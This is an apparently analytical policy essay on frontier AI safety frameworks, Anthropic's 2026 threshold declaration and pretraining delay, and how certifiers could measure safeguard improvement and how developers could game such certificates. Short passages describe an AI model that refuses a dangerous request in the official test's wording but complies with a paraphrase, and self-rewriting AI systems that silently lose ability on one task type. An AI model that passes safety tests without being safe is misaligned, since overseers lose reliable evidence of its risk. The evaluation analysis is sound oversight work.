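On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to the securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed the required acceleration in current models. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

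Here Anthropic treated a trajectory as a reason for caution. A developer wastes some effort if it prepares for a hazard that grows more slowly than expected, but it puts other people at risk if it relaxes its precautions in expectation of better safeguards that don't arrive. A forecast therefore needs much less evidence behind it to justify tightening a requirement than to justify loosening one.

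Anthropic made this declaration less than nine months after reducing the consequences of doing so, which fits the argument that heavy consequences discourage developers from declaring that they have reached a threshold. But one declaration isn't enough to establish that explanation, because Anthropic's models had also become much better at research by then, and the company was about to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to be frank with investors that it didn't have in February.

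Under the policy, the determination committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals. Anthropic had retired the alignment goal three weeks earlier. Two of the relevant goals, on automated investigations and on monitoring AI development, were due on 1 January 2027.

### The delay announced on 30 November

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision.

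Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

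Anthropic required a level of safety before training, found that it had not reached that level, and waited six weeks, which counts against the view that the new policy leaves the company free to do nothing. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably has a modest effect on risk. A developer that cuts its safeguard failure rate by two-thirds a year cuts it by about 12% in six weeks, though the additional staff should help.

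Outsiders can't easily check how real the delay is. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a genuine sacrifice, and a third expected that a whistleblower would expose a sham. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't punish the company for it, although other news may have affected the price.

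The passage also doesn't state what the higher standard is. Anthropic set the requirement itself, could have decided in November not to have one, and will decide in January whether it has met it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so by his standard a voluntary improvement on it would still fall short. In his own essay, Amodei asked for a law to block models that cross capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that such a rule works only if it binds everyone.

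### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The frameworks of Anthropic's two main American competitors are closer to Anthropic's original design. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

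The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one that concerns misuse, the company has to prepare a safety case and judge the risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly. For some abilities that could speed up AI research, the company applies the same review to large-scale internal use. The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights.

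In both frameworks, the company promises a safety level but decides for itself what counts as "sufficiently" or "acceptable". Both also allow for what competitors do. Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. This is close to Anthropic's current position, though Google DeepMind took it earlier and drew less criticism.

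OpenAI's exception has more conditions. It may relax its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can check, at least in part, the public acknowledgment and the relative strength of the safeguards, but the judgment about overall risk is open to the same convenient reasoning that Williams and Freund feared from Anthropic's old exception.

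If several developers had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Suppose the least careful company lets through 20% of the harm and the others let through 5%. The others could all move to 19% and still claim to be more protective than that company, while posing almost four times as much risk as before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company applies it strictly to itself.

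Neither framework lists dated safety goals as Anthropic's Roadmap does, so there is no comparable record of goals met, postponed or dropped. That may soon change, because OpenAI and Google are among the companies due to announce roadmaps under the White House accord.

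## Measuring improvement, and how developers could game it

A roadmap like Anthropic's shows what a developer did and when. To certify that the developer's safeguards improved, someone has to measure them at least twice and compare the results. A change in safety is usually harder to measure than the level of safety at one time, but the argument for certifying improvement depends on a certifier being able to measure the change even when she can't establish how safe the developer is. A developer that wants the certificate can also influence the comparison.

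### Why a change is noisier than a level

Suppose a tester tries 400 attacks on a developer's safeguards and 24 succeed, a failure rate of 6%. A year later she tries 400 attacks on the new version and 16 succeed, which is 4%. The developer announces that it has cut failures by a third.

Another 400 attacks would have given a slightly different count each time. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a failure rate p in n independent tests is √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to 1.19 percentage points for the first result and 0.98 for the second. The change contains the errors of both. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add:

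standard error of the change = √(1.19² + 0.98²) ≈ 1.54 percentage points

The drop of 2 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. If the safeguards hadn't changed, chance would produce a drop that large about one time in ten, so the tester has not established that the safeguards improved.

Suppose the required limit is 1%. The latest result is 3 percentage points above it, or about 3 standard errors. If the true rate were 1%, 16 or more failures in 400 tests would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. The second set of tests is therefore enough to show that the developer fails the standard, even though the two sets together are not enough to establish its trajectory.

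She could run more tests. An 80% chance of confirming a real drop from 6% to 4% would take about 1,900 attacks on each version, which is practical if a computer runs them. She could also use the same 400 attacks on both versions. Suppose the new version stops 8 of the 24 attacks that used to succeed and lets no new ones through. The totals are still 24 and 16, but all eight changes are improvements, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Reusing the attacks works only if they stay secret, since a developer that knew them could block those 400 and little else.

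The arithmetic also assumes that the attacks are independent. If they are 20 variations on each of 20 ideas, and results within each idea have a correlation of 0.2, then 400 tests carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The latest result is then only 1.4 standard errors above the limit, and the drop is 0.6 standard errors, so both findings are doubtful, especially the drop.

A constant bias matters less when measuring changes than when measuring levels. Suppose a tester records failure rates of 6% and then 4%, but real attackers are twice as successful, so the true rates are 12% and 8%. She is wrong about both levels but right that failures fell by a third. This only works if the bias stays the same. Suppose instead that the true rate was 12% in both years, but her methods became dated, so her attacks found half of the failures in the first year and only a third in the second.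 She would still record 6% and then 4%, with no real improvement.

### Regression to the mean

American states tried rewarding measured improvement on a large scale when they began judging schools by changes in test scores. California planned to spend $677 million on teacher incentives in 2001, with bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers at the schools with the largest gains. In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Kane and Staiger (2002) used the scores of nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils to examine how much of such improvement lasted.

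A school's score depends partly on things that persist, such as its teachers, and partly on temporary ones, such as an unusually able group of pupils or a dog barking outside on the day of the test. An ordinary year usually follows a lucky one, so the score falls back. This is regression to the mean, and it makes a school look as if it got worse after a good year and better after a bad one.

Kane and Staiger used this pattern to estimate how much of a typical change was temporary. Good luck this year raises the change from last year and lowers the change to next year by the same amount. The correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5 if all changes were temporary and zero if they all lasted, so multiplying it by −2 gives the temporary share. Their companion paper, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, reports a correlation of −0.37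 for fourth-grade maths, so about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

Schools' scores were much more reliable than the yearly changes in those scores. Among the smallest fifth of schools, temporary factors explained 20% of the variance in scores but 79% of the variance in yearly changes. Among the largest fifth, the figures were 9% and 73%.

North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained the most each year. Over four years, 90 different schools won the 101 awards, and none won every year. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth because their results were noisier, even though their average gains were about the same. Small schools also made up nearly all the elementary schools that received state assistance teams for very poor results.

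Early drafts of the No Child Left Behind Act would have required schools to improve every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, a gain that other states envied. But fewer than 2% of the state's schools improved in both maths and reading in all five years, so the rest would have faced sanctions, and Congress rewrote the rule.

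The same effect would apply to AI developers. Suppose ten developers all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each is tested with 400 attacks. The worst of the ten results will average about 6.7%. When the certifier tests that developer again, she should expect about 5%, an apparent cut of a quarter. If her certificate requires a 20% cut, the developer will probably earn it without improving.

Testers can make their results steadier by running more attacks, an option schools lack because they can't simply enrol more pupils. Some luck remains, since a result may also depend on which experts were available that month and whether one of them had a good idea. Kane and Staiger's remedy for schools is to average several years of results, which more than doubled the share of variation in later performance that they could predict. A three-year average suits AI developers less well, because it would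 include models they have already withdrawn. It would be better to have two or three separate teams measure the baseline within a few weeks of one another.

### When the criteria change

Even a precise comparison is misleading if the two measurements used different criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports the fall as progress that "has deteriorated".

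But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was the first edition to change the indicators. It added some to reflect new developments and made several others stricter. It also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. If those four had averaged 25 and the other nine 47, the overall average would have been 40, and including the newcomers would by itself have accounted for 7 points of the fall.

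Newcomers can't explain the drops at individual companies. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and notes that the criteria had changed. Stricter criteria could explain some of this. A company that met 60 indicators in 2024 and published the same information in 2025 would score 40 if the researchers had tightened 20 of those indicators so that its disclosures no longer met them. Falls as large as Meta's and Mistral's probably include some real loss of transparency, but the totals don't show how much.

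The remedy is to apply both the old and new criteria in the year they change. School test publishers do something similar when they "equate" a new test with the old one, but this can go wrong. In 1999, an equating error led New York City to wrongly send 9,000 pupils to summer school.

A certifier of AI safeguards can't avoid the problem by keeping her criteria fixed, because attackers keep inventing new methods. She would have to test the old and new versions against both old and new attacks. The results might look like this:

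| Failure rate | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6% | 20% |
| New version | 4% | 9% |

The developer's work has made the new version better against both sets of attacks. But the failure rate people face has risen from 6% last year to 9% this year. A developer could truthfully advertise the fall from 6% to 4% on last year's attacks, or from 20% to 9% on this year's. Someone deciding whether the system is safe enough needs to know the current failure rate, which is 9%.

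### Outside scores of AI developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

The scores reflect whether a company commits to a practice, not how well it carries it out, so a company could earn points for defining a capability threshold too high to flag any model. SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers did the work, had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third.

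SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, while this one covers only the frameworks, so the two can't be used to measure a trend. But xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers apply the same criteria to the old and new versions. Both companies lost points on several criteria. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a faster pace of AI research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate, and changed it to a "substantially" faster pace than in the past.

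This is the best evidence of a trajectory in either of the two assessments considered here, but it covers only one revision at each of two companies. It also concerns promises, which companies don't always keep. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Google DeepMind's revision extended its framework to new risks, including manipulation, but made some commitments vaguer, so whether the framework improved overall depends on how much weight a reader gives each change.

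The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is better suited to finding a trend. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added two, and changed only one member of its seven-person panel. The table compares the overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

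| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the average went from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, which was new to the index and scored 0.33, would lower the July average to 1.27. It is hard to tell which of these changes are more than noise, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit. If the seven reviewers' scores for a company typically had a standard deviation of half a grade point, and the errors in the two editions were independent, the standard error of a change would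 be about 0.27. Only xAI and DeepSeek moved by more than that. The actual standard error may be smaller, since most of the reviewers worked on both editions.

Letter grades can make a tiny change look important. OpenAI went from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, which took it across the boundary at 2.3. Anthropic's nearly constant total hides changes in all six areas of the index, with four grades up and two down. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− even though in February it had dropped its commitment to pause, a decision the institute's report urges it to reverse. The reviewers may have given it credit for other features, such as its plans for outside audits.

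Less disclosure can also lower a score. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information. Its practices may also have got worse.

The index provides no evidence of general improvement over those seven months and some evidence that xAI and DeepSeek declined. It would not justify certifying that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind was getting better or worse. Neither assessment measures risk, since both mainly score what companies do and disclose.

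### The ratchet effect

Even with better measurement, a developer could still plan its improvements around the certificate. If a government planner raises a factory's target after every good year, the factory's manager learns to hold back output. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman modelled in 1980.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that an efficient firm has a reason to look less efficient than it is when its regulator can't commit to future rules. If the firm performs very well, it reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator will then ask for more.

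Suppose an AI developer has a safeguard failure rate of 10% and knows how to cut it to 4% immediately. Each year, a certifier awards a certificate to any developer that has cut its failure rate by at least 20% since the year before.

| Year | Rate if it improves at once | Certificate? | Rate if it improves slowly | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | Yes | 8% | Yes |
| 2 | 4% | No | 6.4% | Yes |
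| 3 | 4% | No | 5.1% | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | No | 4.1% | Yes |

The developer earns four certificates instead of one by taking four years to reduce the share of harm its safeguards let through to roughly 4%. If the hazard is 100 units of harm a year, the safeguards let through 23.6 units over the four years, compared with 16 if the developer had improved at once, so the certifier has rewarded it for allowing almost 50% more harm.

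Paying for each point of improvement doesn't solve this. Suppose an insurer takes $1 million off a developer's premium for every percentage point the developer cuts from its previous year's failure rate. If the developer makes a planned one-point improvement a year early, it gets the $1 million now instead of next year. At an interest rate of 10%, it gains only about $91,000 by acting early.

Developers also have good reasons not to delay improvements. A better safeguard prevents incidents and lawsuits, and the engineers who built it will want it used. A company caught holding back a working filter would be in serious trouble if an attack had succeeded in the meantime. Deliberate delay is therefore probably less of a danger than underinvestment, where a company spreads a one-year project over four annual budgets and nobody can prove it could have gone faster. Anthropic met its jailbreak-finding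 goal almost three months early, which is mildly reassuring, but no certificate depended on the timing.

The certifier can reduce the problem by setting the whole schedule in advance: 8% after one year, 6.4% after two, and so on. A developer that reaches 4% immediately will pass in all four years, because the fourth-year target is 4.1%. This works only if developers believe she won't tighten the schedule when one of them does well. She may still need to tighten it if models become more dangerous, so she should base any change on how much the hazard has grown, not on the developer's results.

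### Low baselines, easy goals and selective indicators

A developer can also make its progress look better by starting from a worse position. For example, it might have a new filter ready in March but not switch it on until after the baseline test in April. The certifier should therefore choose the test date, give no warning, and test the version customers are using. She should also ask for the developer's own results from the preceding months, since a sudden rise in failures just before the baseline would need explaining.

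Easy goals are harder to detect because an outsider may not know what is difficult. One way to judge is to compare a goal with what other companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best score in their sample on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. A goal that a smaller company has already met may still be worth pursuing, but it shouldn't count as ambitious.

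The certifier could also ask a developer to state, as Anthropic does, how confident it is of meeting each goal, and give less credit for goals the developer rated as nearly certain. A developer might understate its confidence to earn more credit, but the certifier will notice if it keeps meeting goals that it gave a 50% chance.

Developers can also change a goal after seeing their results. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but a certifier would have wanted to judge Grok 4 by the thresholds set before anyone saw its results.

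If a developer can choose which results to publish, it will often find some that look good. Suppose it tracks ten independent indicators, none of which has really changed. If each has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The certifier can prevent this by naming the indicators beforehand and publishing the results for all of them, including those that got worse.

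Even then, developers may improve the indicator without improving safety. Kane and Staiger cite a study of Kentucky, where gains in fourth-grade maths were four times as large on the state's own test as on a national test with no rewards attached. When researchers asked Kentucky teachers why scores had risen, more than half said greater familiarity with the test had been important, and only 16% pointed to broad gains in knowledge and skills. In New Jersey, 86% of pupils could add decimals set out vertically, but only 46% could add them when they were set out in a row.

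An AI model might refuse a dangerous request in the wording used by the official test but comply with a paraphrase. The certifier therefore needs a second set of attacks that the developer has never seen and whose results don't affect the certificate. If results improve much more on the official test than on the second set, most of the gain probably comes from preparing for the test.

### Losses that add up

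A rising average can also hide a safeguard that is getting worse. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied a similar problem in AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, with a rule deciding whether to keep each change. When the rule did not protect each kind of task separately, the system became much worse at one kind at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even as its average score rose. An inspector who compared only the first and final versions would have missed all 13 losses, because none was visible in the final version.

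Requiring that no area gets worse is too strict, because measurements are noisy. California gave schools awards only if every sufficiently large racial or ethnic group improved, which Kane and Staiger compare to making a school flip a coin for each group and win every time. If a developer improved in six areas, and each improvement had an independent 90% chance of showing up in the measurements, all six would show up only 53% of the time.

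The certifier has to tolerate small declines, so her choice of baseline matters. If she allows each area to slip by up to 2 points from the previous year, an area can lose 20 points in ten years without breaking the rule. Hamm and Zhang prove that a fixed baseline prevents such losses from accumulating. Comparing each area with its best past result also prevents this. None of their 30 runs lost a category under either rule.

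For companies, the best-ever rule has two drawbacks. A lucky result sets a standard that the developer may never really have met. And a developer that knows it must match its best year from then on has a reason to avoid an outstanding one, which brings back the ratchet effect. Software that edits its own instructions presumably doesn't plan around the rule, so the experiments don't test for this. The starting baseline is probably the better choice for a certifier, although it lets a developer give up all its later gains.

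Hamm and Zhang also have the evaluator keep the test questions hidden and reveal only whether each change passed. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test, but a developer that learns only that a change failed won't know what to fix. The certifier could release each set of attacks after replacing it with a new one.

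## Certificates that combine a minimum level with improvement

Even a certifier who measures improvement fairly has to decide what to do about a developer that is improving but isn't yet safe enough. She could refuse it a certificate or give it a full or temporary one. Regulators and standard-setters have faced the same choice with hospitals, schools, military contractors and companies that promise to cut their emissions.

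### Four rules

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 15, and a developer counts as improving if it has cut its risk by at least 20% in the past year. A certifier could use any of these rules:

- Both: the developer must be at or below 15 and improving.
- Either: the developer must be at or below 15, or improving.
- Conditional: a developer at or below 15 gets an ordinary certificate. One between 15 and 20 gets a certificate for six months, which lapses unless it reaches 15 in that time.
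- Target: the developer must have reached 15, or have promised to reach it within two years and be on schedule.

The table applies them to four imaginary developers. It assumes that F and G have made the promise and are keeping to their schedules.

| Developer | Risk last year → now | Both | Either | Conditional | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 → 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | 18 → 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
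| F | 60 → 30 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| G | 20 → 18 | No | No | For six months | Yes |

F poses twice the acceptable risk but gets a certificate under Either and Target. Conditional lets only G exceed the limit, slightly and briefly.

The Both rule rejects F, but it also rejects D, the safest of the four, because of how it measures improvement. Risk is the hazard multiplied by the safeguard failure rate, so if D's hazard doubled during the year, D must have halved its failure rate to keep its risk at 5. A better rule would require safeguards to improve at least as fast as the hazard grows. D would then pass, and a developer whose hazard hadn't grown wouldn't have to improve.

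### Medicare's hospital bonuses

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses a version of Either. It holds back a small share of its payments to about 3,000 hospitals and redistributes the money according to performance. On each measure, a hospital can earn achievement points for doing at least as well as the median hospital, or improvement points for doing better than it used to. Medicare counts whichever is higher.

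Suppose the median hospital gives the right antibiotic to 70% of its pneumonia patients, and the top tenth average 90%. One hospital stays at 75%, and Medicare's formula gives it 3 points out of 10 for achievement. Another rises from 40% to 68%, which earns no points for achievement but 5 for improvement. The second hospital scores higher even though its patients are still less likely to receive the right antibiotic.

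GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2017) found that about 20% of the hospitals receiving bonuses had below-median quality scores (345 of 1,609 in 2017). GAO traced this to an efficiency score, based on Medicare's spending per patient, which was added to the formula in 2015 and soon made up a quarter of the total. The Either rule, a different part of the formula, could be expected to cause similar damage. One hospital with a quality score of 25.5, below the median of 29, finished just ahead of a hospital that scored 40, because it was much cheaper.

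Missing data made this worse. If a hospital lacked a score in one area, often because it had too few patients to measure, Medicare spread that area's weight over the others. Efficiency could then count for up to 71% of the total score. In 2017, 68% of hospitals with missing scores got a bonus, compared with 50% of those with complete scores.

Medicare was already awarding improvement points in 2013 and 2014, before it added the efficiency score, yet only 64 hospitals with below-median quality received bonuses in the first year and none did in the second. This suggests that improvement points weren't the main reason such hospitals received bonuses later. But GAO's quality scores included improvement points, so a poor hospital that had improved quickly could have counted as a high-quality one. The report is therefore strong evidence against letting a good result in one area make up for a bad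 one in another, but only weak evidence for or against improvement points.

The law that created the programme also forbids Medicare to set minimum performance standards for the scores, so Medicare couldn't exclude the worst hospitals. In an earlier report, from 2015, GAO found that most bonuses and penalties came to less than 0.5% of the payments concerned, and it saw no apparent change in quality trends.

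An AI developer could exploit the same two weaknesses. Excellent protection of customers' data shouldn't offset weak safeguards against biological misuse. If a developer has never tested for a hazard, it should fail in that area rather than have its scores in other areas count for more.

### Schools and the 10% rule

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, let American schools pass either by meeting a target or by improving enough. Congress had dropped a plan to make every school improve every year. The act instead required states to set rising targets for the share of pupils who met the state standard, reaching 100% by 2014. A school that missed a target for some group of pupils could still pass through a "safe harbor" if it cut the share of that group below standard by 10% in a year and the group made progress on another indicator, such as the graduation rate.

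The 10% is a proportion of the failures, not ten percentage points. If 60% of pupils are below standard, the school has to cut that to 54% the next year and 48.6% the year after. At that rate, halving the original figure takes about seven years, since 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. A school could pass under the safe harbor in all seven years and still have 29% of its pupils below standard.

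Some schools would also qualify by luck. If a school tests 100 pupils a year, each with a 50% chance of being below standard, the number below standard will fall by at least 10% in nearly one year in four, even if the school hasn't improved.

The target caused at least as much trouble as the exception. By 2011 about half of the country's public schools were missing their targets, according to the Center on Education Policy, a research group. In 2012 the federal government began excusing states from the 2014 deadline, and in 2015 Congress replaced the law. A minimum that few organisations can meet may be abandoned before it protects anyone.

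Giving schools and hospitals credit for improvement made sense because judging them only by results would punish them for where they started. A school doesn't choose how much its pupils know when they arrive, and a hospital in a poor area can't choose healthier patients. This argument is much weaker for an AI developer, because it chooses how capable a model to build and when to release it.

The 10% rate would also be far too slow for a growing hazard. If the hazard doubled every year and the developer cut its safeguard failure rate by 10% a year, the risk would rise by 80% a year.

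### The Pentagon's conditional certificate

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information. Its first version had five levels and combined security controls with "maturity processes". *DOD Suspends CMMC Version 1.0 and Charts a New Course*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that these processes tested how well a contractor had established its security practices, for example whether it had documented them and, at higher levels, whether it reviewed how well they worked.

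In 2021 the Pentagon reviewed the scheme after receiving more than 850 public comments. Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) announced that the second version would have three levels and no maturity processes. The stated aim was to streamline the scheme, and the notice contains no evidence on whether mature contractors were more or less secure than others. A later notice in the Federal Register (2023) lists the review's goals, which included "minimizing barriers to compliance" while keeping contractors accountable.

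The second version also let contractors qualify conditionally before they had met every requirement. According to the rule's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, Level 2 has 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on its importance. It needs at least 88 points, or 80%, to get a conditional certificate.

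The contractor must also meet all the most important requirements immediately. It can postpone only requirements worth one point, with one exception for encryption. Under the scoring rules in the eCFR, a contractor loses 3 points if its encryption lacks official validation and 5 if it uses no encryption, and it can postpone only the validation. It also can't postpone six other requirements, including controls on physical access and a written security plan.

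A contractor that misses 20 one-point requirements scores 90 and can get a conditional certificate, but one that misses a single five-point requirement can't, even though it scores 105. This avoids the weakness in Medicare's scoring, because a contractor can't make up for a serious gap by meeting any number of minor requirements.

The contractor then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps and pass another assessment. If it fails, the certificate expires and the contractor can't win further contracts that require one until it qualifies again. The notice for the related contract rule, which took effect on 10 November 2025, repeats the 180-day limit (Federal Register, 2025).

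Some lawyers thought the conditions too strict. Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* urged the Pentagon to accept any contractor with 88 points and to consider how companies were working to improve. A contractor missing four five-point controls would then have qualified with 90 points. This would have helped small firms but left the most serious gaps open for up to six months.

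The scheme hasn't run long enough to show how many contractors close their gaps in time. Outside assessments were due to become a common requirement in November 2026, but *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended this phase in July. Officials blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. The earlier phase, which relies mostly on self-assessment, remains in force.

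Contractors' self-assessments aren't very reassuring. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that scores were at an all-time high in August even though contractors doubted them. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the Pentagon in response to its request for comments that third-party verification was "indispensable". That is probably right, because a deadline has little force if the company decides for itself whether it has met it.

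### Climate targets

The best-known example of Target is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' plans to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A group of environmental and business organisations founded it in 2015. To have a target approved as in line with 1.5°C of warming under SBTi's standard method, a company must plan to cut its direct emissions, and those from the energy it buys, by at least 4.2% of the starting amount each year. A company that emits 100 units now would have to emit no more than 58 in ten years.

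The initiative approves a company's plan if it is ambitious enough. It doesn't limit what the company may emit today, so a company with an approved plan may still have high emissions.

A target for a single year also lets the company put off the work. If the company above cuts its emissions steadily, it emits 769 units over the ten years. If it waits nine years and then makes the whole cut at once, it emits 958, about 25% more, and still meets the target. Yearly milestones would prevent this.

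*Science-Based Targets: On Target?* (Giesekam et al., 2021) examined 81 companies that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative early. Most of their targets were on course or already met, but nearly half of the companies were behind on at least one. The companies had made less progress on emissions from suppliers and customers, which are harder to control.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, most of which predated SBTi approval. 88 companies missed their targets, 320 stopped reporting on them, and the other 633 met them. The success rate was therefore 61% if all the companies that stopped reporting failed, and 92% if they all succeeded. The press covered only three of the 88 known failures.

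These results show that a public target can be more than advertising. But nearly a third of the companies stopped reporting on their targets, apparently with few consequences. A certificate based on a target should treat a company that stops reporting as having missed it.

The SBTi has enforced its deadline for submitting targets. Companies have two years to submit a target after announcing that they will set one. In March 2024 the SBTi publicly marked 239 companies' commitments as removed because they hadn't submitted their net-zero targets in time, although some kept approved near-term targets. The SBTi penalised these companies for failing to submit targets rather than for emitting too much.

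Delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions does lasting harm because the gases accumulate. Delay could be worse with catastrophic AI risks, since a developer that misses its target may already have caused a disaster by the time anyone checks.

### AI laws under the four rules

American state laws don't yet fit any of the four rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes its own framework and can later weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

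The original, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's law requires a yearly audit, but the audit mainly checks a developer against its own safety framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that state laws on safety frameworks don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

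The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict the model, withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. The chapter therefore requires a minimum level of safety but not a rate of improvement. The developer proposes that level, although the EU's AI Office can challenge a lax one.

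The three main AI bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a block would rest on a judgement about the particular model. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes its safety level a condition of release, but neither bill rewards improvement.

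The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which addresses the hazard directly. A developer whose safeguards improve slowly could still keep its risk steady if its models' capabilities also grew slowly. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a hazard that doubled every eight months would grow almost fivefold in that time.

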